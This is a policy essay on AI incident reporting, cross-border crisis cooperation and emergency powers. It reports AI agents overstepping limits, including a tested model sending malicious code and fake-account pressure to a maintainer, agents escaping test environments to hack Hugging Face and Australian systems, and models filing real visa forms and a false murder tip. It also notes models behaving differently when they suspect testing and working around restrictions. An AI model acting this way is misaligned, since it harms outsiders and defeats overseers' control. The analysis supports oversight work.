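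The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, with legal protection for those who report. It also recommends exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Australia would encourage frontier developers to do research and safety work in the country to gain leverage over them, which suggests it has little now. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. How much changes will depend heavily on that bill, because several of the recommendations are only to consider or explore a change.

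Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute both helped with the review, even though it covered the government's own handling of the breach. The NTSB's independence is meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest. While the findings were unpublished, outsiders could not check whether the recommendations followed from them.

### The British test that caused an incident

A safety institute can also cause an incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

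AISI published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

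The investigation supports giving institutes a larger role. AISI could rerun the model that caused the incident, but the outside investigators at OpenAI could not rerun the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. AISI also disclosed an embarrassing failure within about three months.

But AISI was investigating its own test, much as OpenAI had investigated its own agents. If AISI became Britain's crisis authority, it might have to decide whether one of its own mistakes was an emergency. An institute from another country could lead the inquiry in such cases. Gomez and colleagues classified a similar case as an alert, so under their criteria the other institutes would probably have been told about this incident. In the similar case, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a maintainer who had rejected its work.

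### China's emergency planning

China added AI incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, listing them alongside natural disasters and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the more detailed guidelines that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery.

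Companies that provide generative AI are responsible for much of the work. Under the guidelines, they should prepare before an emergency, monitor continuously for signs of one, act quickly when it occurs, and assess their own response afterwards. TC260 also recommends automated, real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

The guidelines are not binding. Regulations in force since 2023 require many providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, but the assessment covers matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise,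 only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

Chinese authorities can nevertheless act quickly. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. China's computer emergency team also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

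This speed comes with a concentration of roles in the Chinese government, which makes AI policy and also invests in, buys from, supplies and regulates the AI industry. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the tensions this creates. Another country could adopt the severity levels and the four phases without giving its government all those roles, but it would then need another way to make companies cooperate quickly.

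### Sovereignty, secrecy and uneven capacity

Governments may refuse to let foreign experts examine a model, or refuse to restrict a domestic company at another country's request. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge are the hardest countries to bind to an agreement.

Supporters can reply that a first agreement need not involve inspections. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Cold War rivals agreed to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that might affect them. A similar agreement on AI could require a government that learns a model has attacked systems in another country to warn that country, and let each country decide how to respond. This seems much easier to achieve than sharing model weights. But it would have helped Australia only if the US government had known about the breach, so the agreement would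 depend on each country requiring its own developers to report incidents, as the EU does.

Sharing also makes secrecy harder, since every extra institute that learns of an unrepaired flaw could leak it. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore start with countries that already exchange intelligence, such as the Five Eyes group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They also recommend diplomatic back-channels. These might work well in the first hours of a crisis, but they are hard to reconcile with the transparency that Wilkinson and colleagues demand elsewhere, because legislators might never learn what their governments had agreed to.

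The institutes could reduce this conflict by sharing information in stages. At first they would exchange only what others need to recognise and stop the attack, and they would publish a fuller account once the developer had fixed the flaw. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or combined reports for details that companies want to keep from competitors.

Many countries could do little if they were warned of a serious AI incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses the public evidence on 24 countries. About a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 percent had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises, and around 40 percent had them for emergency response. Such arrangements are probably less common worldwide, because 13 of the 24 are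 high-income countries and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. Published arrangements may also work badly in practice, as Australia discovered.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer economies suffered from the financial crisis but had little influence over the banking rules that followed. To keep countries with little capacity from ending up in the same position with AI, they propose regional crisis hubs and shared forensic laboratories. A country that cannot test a frontier model could still receive an alert and tell its hospitals to disconnect an agent. But rapid-response teams drawn from allied institutes would presumably help their own members first.

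Some countries may look elsewhere for help. One possible source is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026 and whose aims include safe and fair AI development. But if the two groups do not exchange alerts, members of one could miss a warning sent to the other. They could begin by sharing a list of emergency contacts who answer at any hour, which would have saved Australia the day and a half in which OpenAI's email sat unread.

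## What must be reported, and who may see the reports

A list of emergency contacts helps only if the company that discovers an incident decides to call, and at present that decision is mostly the company's own. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test. They add that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

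Officials want reports for different reasons, which call for different rules. Stopping an attack in progress requires a few facts within hours, while learning why models misbehave requires a detailed account that may take weeks to write. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public policy purposes.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, much as Winter and Bullock recommend. The law's threshold is too high for that purpose. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met it. The Carnegie report concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

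### The rules compared

The table below covers two state laws, the EU's AI Act, two bills in Congress and one set of federal guidance. Illinois has the same deadline as New York and essentially the same definition of an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act is Nathaniel Moran's June 2026 bill. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes its terms, citing Reuters. The guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October.

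| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses and internal use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Actual harm, from bodily injury up to catastrophe; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours after discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office | Near misses mostly excluded; deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count | In force |
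| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | Essentially the same | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | No general duty to report near misses | In force, with fines |
| FRONTIER Act | A critical safety incident, including any loss of control | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | A harmless loss of control counts, even in internal use | Bill |
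| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or bypass safeguards; unauthorised access to model weights; weapons, cyber and other public safety threats | Seven days after discovery | Commerce Department, which must tell Congress of the gravest cases within 48 hours | An attempt counts even if it fails | Bill |
| Federal guidance | A control incident or near miss | No binding deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Covers both, including during development and testing | Voluntary |

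Existing laws define reportable incidents mainly by harm, while the two bills and the guidance put more weight on what the model did. A harm threshold is easy to apply, because a company usually knows whether somebody died, and it limits the number of reports. With a rule based on behaviour, officials can learn of a problem before anyone is harmed, but the developer's staff have to judge whether an odd event qualifies.

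The federal guidance describes such behaviour most carefully. Its definition of a control incident covers breaches of limits that the operator only implied, and events that affect nobody outside the company. The agent's actions must be significant and "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. An agent that obeys malicious text hidden in a web page therefore falls outside the definition. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may have caused only a control incident.

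The agencies based ten practices on this definition, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies should give agents only the access they need, rehearse their response, set up a way for outsiders to report trouble, and decide in advance how to grade incidents. Three of the practices apply after an incident: working with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

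### Three events under these rules

California said the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the company had to, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is some evidence that an authority with real powers can do more with a vague definition than a state office can with a precise one that excludes the incident.

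If OpenAI had recognised what it found on 5 July, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have required a report before the attack on Hugging Face began. Moran's bill would have given the company until 12 July, the attack's second day.

Under the federal guidance, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May, when its agents reached the internet without permission. OpenAI has since said that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. They had instructions to hack, but not to hack that company, so "uninstructed" is accurate only if it refers to the particular action rather than the general assignment.

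The visa applications filed during Anthropic's testing caused much less trouble. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model being tested was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

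No state or European rule would have required a report of this case. The FRONTIER Act might have, but it does not define loss of control, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the term covers a model that files the right form in the wrong place. Moran's bill also seems a poor fit, because the model got around a broken page, which was not obviously a safeguard. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance. That seems right for the 20 applications together, although a single incomplete form may not be "significant". The first application was at least a near miss, and if Anthropic had noticed and corrected the problem in May, it could probably have prevented the other 19.

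The third event began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model filled out the form, suggesting that it might know something about one of the cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic detected the submission in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

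The tip is harder to classify than the visa forms, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on real websites. It was fairly predictable that the model would submit a form, so one could call this a badly designed test. But implied limits also count under the guidance, and an operator should not have to tell an agent not to send false information about a murder.

None of the deadlines would have helped Philadelphia much. They generally start when the company discovers an incident, or has reason to believe there was one, so a 72-hour rule might have cut about a week from the 81-day delay. The rest of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the incident. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so a law that applies only above a high computing threshold might not cover it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, propose that regulators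 look instead at how autonomously a model acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. By those criteria, a small model that acts autonomously on random websites deserves more attention than a large one that only answers questions.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's first recommendation is to include near misses in mandatory reporting. This would cover earlier signs, such as the first visa application, before anyone had to agree on whether they amounted to a full incident. GovAI's second recommendation is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which matters for all three events because each occurred in a test.

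The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Near misses would add to that number. A small agency that received a full report on each would soon stop reading them.

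Setting different deadlines for different events would make reporting manageable. A developer could report within 72 hours if an agent reached an outsider's systems or defeated a control that the company relies on elsewhere, and send a list of the remaining near misses every three months. But this requires a common scale of severity, which does not exist yet. The federal guidance has each company set its own criteria and leaves incident severity scores to future work. Until regulators settle on a scale, one company may classify an incident as minor that another would classify as serious, so their totals will be hard to compare.

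GovAI's third recommendation is independent investigation of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. The visa forms and the false tip would probably not qualify separately, but an investigator might want to examine what they have in common. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Almost everything outsiders know about that pattern comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact as minimal and leaves out some detail to protect the organisations involved.

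The fourth recommendation, more reliable attribution of agents, would help victims. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and the Philadelphia tip looked like any other spam in the records. An operator could label everything its agents send. An agent might remove a label it controls, so it would be better for the operator to add the label at a network gateway, which the federal guidance already recommends for monitoring agents' internet traffic. Criminals would not label their agents, so labels would help much more with control incidents than with misuse.

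Fifth, GovAI would specify what data developers must preserve. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, but when a compromised service is holding up everyone's work, engineers have a strong reason to rebuild it before saving evidence. OpenAI lost most of the agents' early messages this way. A legal duty would give engineers a reason to copy the data first.

The sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbours. The seventh is for developers to plan how to fix what failed, and for someone to follow up and share the lessons across the industry. Anthropic said in October that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but no American law requires anyone outside the company to check whether the change worked. Somebody should check, because an uncorrected problem can easily recur, as the 19 visa applications in August show.

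The seven recommendations do not include a separate duty to warn the victim, though Philadelphia's police and Australia's government both needed such a warning. They also depend on developers knowing what their models do. Matias and Zhang point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe incidents on other people's machines, and they would extend reporting to the businesses that deploy such models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, its victims would probably find it before the model's developer did.

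### Candour and accountability

A useful report can also put the company that writes it at legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid account may set out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use to prove fault. If a company expects its report to be quoted in court, it will probably have lawyers write it and remove the engineers' doubts.

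Safe harbours differ in how much protection they give. A narrow one keeps the report out of court but lets a victim or regulator prove the same facts from other evidence, while a broad one excuses the reporter for the incident itself. The 2024 proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* is closer to the narrow kind, because it would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. The protection for pilots who report to NASA falls in between, since it covers the report and waives some penalties.

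Narrow protection suits aviation better than AI, because crash investigators can often examine wreckage, radar tracks and cockpit recordings. After a control incident, the operator holds the agents' reasoning and most of the logs, so a victim who cannot use the operator's report may have very little other evidence. A legislature could protect only the company's analysis, including what its engineers say about their own mistakes, and leave the original logs available to courts and regulators. Victims could then hire their own experts to interpret the logs, though this would be expensive.

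The value of a safe harbour depends on how much liability companies face without one. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly face no liability when an agent breaks out and hacks someone, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If that is correct, a safe harbour from that law would give companies little reason to report. They still have to worry about state investigations, private lawsuits and European fines, as well as bad publicity, which no safe harbour can prevent.

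Conditions on the safe harbour can limit what the public gives up. A company might keep its protection only if it reports on time, preserves the logs, warns anyone affected and conceals no important fact. The law could also exclude any incident that injures someone, as NASA's scheme excludes accidents. The safe harbour would then mainly encourage reports of near misses, which officials are least likely to hear about from anyone else.

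The 2024 proposal also suggests something like a bond for voluntary schemes, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as they participated in good faith. A company that spends billions on AI would hardly notice a small bond, and a large one would give whoever judges "good faith" a good deal of power over the company. GovAI's more modest idea, a pilot, seems better for now. A regulator could spend a year protecting reports of near misses that affected no outsiders, then check whether companies reported more of them and did so more frankly.

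### One federal channel or several readers

The executive branch is building its own channels for incident reports. The federal guidance sets out ways to share information on incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA, and the Pentagon's technology chief is designing a separate process for the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites, including state and local ones. Under these arrangements, Congress, the states and the public learn only what the administration or the company chooses to tell them.

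There is a reasonable case for one confidential channel. An office that receives every report can notice when the same failure occurs at two companies, which neither company could see alone. A developer has to write only one report during an emergency. Confidentiality also protects organisations that did nothing wrong. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

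But the people who need to act are often not the ones who receive the report. A report to Washington about the false tip would not have helped Philadelphia's police unless somebody passed it on, and Anthropic had to notify them separately. Other developers also need to know. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Matias and Zhang write, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Officials might eventually have passed on a secret report about the Hugging Face breach to those companies, but the public announcement prompted them to look immediately.

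The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, a formal notice that usually goes from a company to an authority. It warns lawmakers against rules that accidentally make sharing information trigger a duty to report. The concern is fair, since a company might stop warning its competitors if every warning were treated as an admission of wrongdoing. But an exchange among developers does not help hospitals or police departments.

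Sending copies of the reports to Congress would let someone outside the executive branch check whether officials acted on what they knew. Moran's bill would require this within 48 hours, but only for the most serious threats. If the Commerce Department decides which threats those are, it can avoid awkward questions by rating an incident one level lower. Giving Congress a regular list of every report, with a line or two on each, would make that harder to hide.

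The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to state attorneys general who ask for them, but they are also the officials most likely to sue. A company that knows dozens of them may read its report has good reason to say less. States could instead receive reports through their emergency services offices, as California does, and require prosecutors to request the underlying evidence separately. States would still learn about incidents that the federal government had ignored, and companies could write a little more freely.

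The public rarely needs the technical details, and publishing them too early could help attackers. It does need to know that an incident happened, which company's model was involved, whom it affected and whether the company has fixed the problem. A law could delay publication until the repair is finished, but only up to a fixed deadline, so that an unfinished repair could not justify secrecy indefinitely. Officials who wanted to withhold more after that date would have to explain why to a congressional committee.

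These questions were still open in November 2026, when NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported the results of a meeting with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for superintelligence.) NIST listed the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### How to tell whether reporting works

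The case for more reporting rests partly on experience in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine of them, lists several uses for incident data: preventing repeats, revealing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Finding out whether AI reports would achieve these things will take evidence other than the number of reports, which could rise because agents are escaping more often, because companies are monitoring them better, or only because the reporting threshold has changed.

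The time between an incident and its discovery would be a better measure. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the false tip, and OpenAI had documented the Australian breach 54 days after it happened. If reporting rules make companies watch their agents more closely, those intervals should shrink, and developers should find more incidents before victims or newspapers do.

Repeated incidents are even more informative. Suppose a developer reports that its agents submit real forms when a practice form fails to load, and regulators circulate the lesson. If agents at other companies still do this a year later, the reports are not improving safety, however many there are. Investigators could also replay old incidents with newer models, as Britain's AISI did, though the results are again in doubt if the models recognise the test.

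Somebody also needs to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Independent testers could stage harmless escapes inside a developer's systems, without warning the staff who monitor them, and count how many the company detects and reports. Such tests would be especially useful because monitoring may be weak. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models in test environments. But a staged escape would probably be easier to catch than a real one. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise the problem.

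To learn whether reporting reduces repeat incidents, regulators could introduce new reporting duties one at a time, perhaps starting with near misses in cybersecurity tests, and check whether repeats fall faster there than elsewhere. Comparing states will not help much, because the same few companies operate in all of them. Comparing the years before and after New York's and Illinois' laws take effect is also difficult, because the models will have changed too.

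So far, the best evidence that reporting helps is in detection. Other developers found incidents of their own after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI discovered the Australian breach when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old runs. Nobody has yet shown that agents escape less often as a result. If detection improves for a year or two but the same failures keep happening, governments should probably spend less effort on collecting reports and more on making companies fix the reported problems.

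## Whether emergency powers end when the emergency does

To make a company fix a dangerous model, a government may first have to order the company to stop using it. Officials who gain that power in a crisis may want to keep it. Emergency powers over AI are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on whether they would end comes from earlier emergencies, such as wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics.

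In many countries, the constitution lets a leader claim sweeping powers by declaring an emergency. American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from statutes, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Congress can therefore decide when those powers end, and it tried to do so in 1976.

### Why American emergencies rarely end

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying what would happen if Congress ended the emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee found that three other emergencies were still in force. Little, writing for History.com, lists them as Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon declared. One of Nixon's concerned a postal strike that had ended years earlier.

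The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. When a president declares an emergency under the Act, powers in other statutes become available. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counts more than 130 such provisions, on subjects from communications networks to bank accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). POGO's *Fact Sheet*, from a government watchdog group, describes the Act's three original safeguards:

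- An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.
- Congress could end an emergency at any time by a resolution that the president could not veto.
- Congress would consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency with a resolution the president could not veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive without sending its decision to the president for signature. Congress then rewrote the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto, as Soren Dayton explained in testimony to a House committee in 2023. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019, both houses voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both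 resolutions, and the emergency continued.

Members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

The Act says that each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency every six months, but both houses have treated these reviews as optional and mostly neglected them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under Frank Church, who had helped lead the committee behind the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another meeting to discuss ending an emergency until 2005 or later.

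In 2025 the House of Representatives went further and suspended the Act's deadline for acting on a resolution to end an emergency. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report such a resolution, so opponents of Trump's tariffs could have used it to force a vote. To prevent this, House leaders added clauses to the procedural rules for unrelated bills. One provided that no day from 9 April to 30 September would count as a "calendar day" under the Act, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. The last of these clauses expired on 31 January 2026. Eleven days later, the House passed a resolution, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), to end the emergency behind the duties on Canadian goods, so a majority was evidently willing to vote against the president once the rules allowed it.

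That leaves the yearly expiry, which the president can prevent by publishing a notice. *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that on 5 November 2026 the House met for two minutes, the Senate met for 29 seconds, and Congress received four renewal notices. One renewed the Iran emergency that President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, the oldest still in force. The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies on the day of the renewal notices. Its list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, shows 91 declarations up to June 2026, so more than half of the emergencies declared under the Act are probably still in force.

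The list also shows that an expiry can change very little. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because a renewal notice came late, and the next notice continued it. Another emergency, which protected Russian property linked to a uranium deal, expired in 2013, but a year earlier President Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property.

Not all long emergencies are abuses. Most of those on the list provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and Congress might well approve many of them if it had to vote. But it doesn't have to, so nobody can tell which ones it still supports.

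Presidents can also use the Act for ordinary policy. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed wind farms. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that this contradiction shows the shortage was a pretext. Trump renewed the emergency a year later without further explanation.

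### What courts have been willing to stop

American courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question that they should not decide. Diamond counts nearly 100 statutory powers whose only meaningful condition is that the president has declared an emergency, which leaves a judge little to review.

Courts are more willing to decide what a statute allows than whether an emergency exists. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The decision upheld a lower court's ruling against two sets of duties (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Trump had based the tariffs on emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The Court did not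 have to decide whether either was a real emergency.

By the time of the ruling, the first of these tariffs had been in effect for just over a year, and the government had collected more than $130 billion. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, Section 122 of the Trade Act, caps such duties at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Moving the president from a power with no real deadline to one with a firm deadline was a considerable achievement, but it came slowly. By comparison, the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company could give in to an unlawful AI order, or go out of business, long before a court decided a case of this kind.

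### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It briefly extended them twice, then in 2006 made 14 permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two covered the collection of business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone.

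Secrecy can make a sunset clause ineffective, as it did with Section 215, the business records provision. Intelligence officials had secretly interpreted the provision as permission to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, although many members did not know of this interpretation. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute did not authorise it. When the provision was due to expire again a few weeks later, Congress renewed it only with a ban on the bulk collection of phone records.

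In March 2020, the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and both remaining provisions lapsed. The government could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

The sunsets helped by giving opponents of the phone records programme a date by which Congress had to act, and they eventually ended two powers, though only after more than 18 years. Most of the temporary powers had become permanent law within five years. The earlier renewals were also a weak check, because many of those voting did not know how officials were using the power.

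### Britain's stricter statute

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 makes emergency powers harder to obtain and much harder to keep. Its definition of an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting energy supplies, health services or communications. A large AI-driven attack on hospitals would probably qualify. Ministers may then make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, if they meet three tests:

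- The emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- The need is urgent, and existing law might be too slow or not effective enough.

Each regulation must also be proportionate to the emergency. Regulations may not impose military service, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights.

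Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and Parliament must be recalled if it is on a long break. The regulations lapse unless both houses approve them within seven days. Parliament can amend or cancel them, and even approved regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones, but these must meet the same tests and win both houses' approval again.

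Britain's Civil Contingencies Act fixes nearly every fault of the National Emergencies Act on paper, but no British government used the emergency powers it grants in its first 20 years. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers based England's first lockdown on a 1984 public health law, and the House of Commons did not debate the lockdown regulations until more than five weeks after they took effect. Parliament also passed a new Coronavirus Act, and most of its temporary powers had expired by the end of March 2022, two years after it became law.

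Strict limits on one power can lead officials to use another with fewer limits. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to prevent this by making its emergency power the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Britain's experience suggests that such a clause matters as much as the deadlines.

### Three theories of emergency power

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes making a state of emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. Ackerman, a legal scholar, was writing about terrorism. He argues that after a major attack a government has to show a frightened public that it is in control, but the attackers have no prospect of replacing it. The main danger is therefore that the government will be too strong in the long run, rather than too weak in the short run.

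Under Ackerman's plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature voted to extend it for two or three months. A further two-month extension would require 60 percent of the vote, the next 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman calls these rising thresholds a "supermajoritarian escalator".

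In the US House, with all 435 members voting, those thresholds would be 261, 305 and 348 votes. The 80 percent requirement would apply after six to eight months, and from then on just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, a president needs the support of just over a third of one house to extend an emergency indefinitely.

Letting a majority renew an emergency indefinitely is simpler, but it has a poor record. When Ackerman wrote, Israel's parliament could extend a state of emergency by a simple majority for up to a year at a time, and the country had been in one since its creation in 1948. Under his plan, a governing party would need the opposition's help to keep renewing an emergency. He also expects presidents to use their powers with more restraint if they know they will soon need opposition votes. Legislators who fear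 looking weak could support the first extensions and oppose a later one.

Ackerman would let the opposition control the committees that oversee an emergency, so that the government could not hide its mistakes from the people voting on whether to renew its emergency powers. But he thinks no legal structure could protect civil liberties if attacks came too often. AI agents that escape from tests several times a year could create the same problem.

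John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino focus on a different safeguard in *The Law of the Exception* (2004): the official who declares an emergency should not be the one who gains power from it. Their model is the Roman dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, and the dictator had to give up the office within six months. Ackerman notes that Rome named about 90 dictators in 300 years and that none overstayed. (The later dictators Sulla and Caesar did not accept the six-month limit, but by then the old office had been out of use for more than a century.)

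Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary both finds that an emergency exists and issues the order. Congress could have a judge or a public safety institute make the finding instead. The Roman rule worked partly because a consul lost power by appointing a dictator, and so had a reason to refuse. A safety institute, by contrast, would lose nothing by declaring an emergency and might gain money and influence. A judge seems the better choice, because a judge's position does not depend on how many AI emergencies there are.

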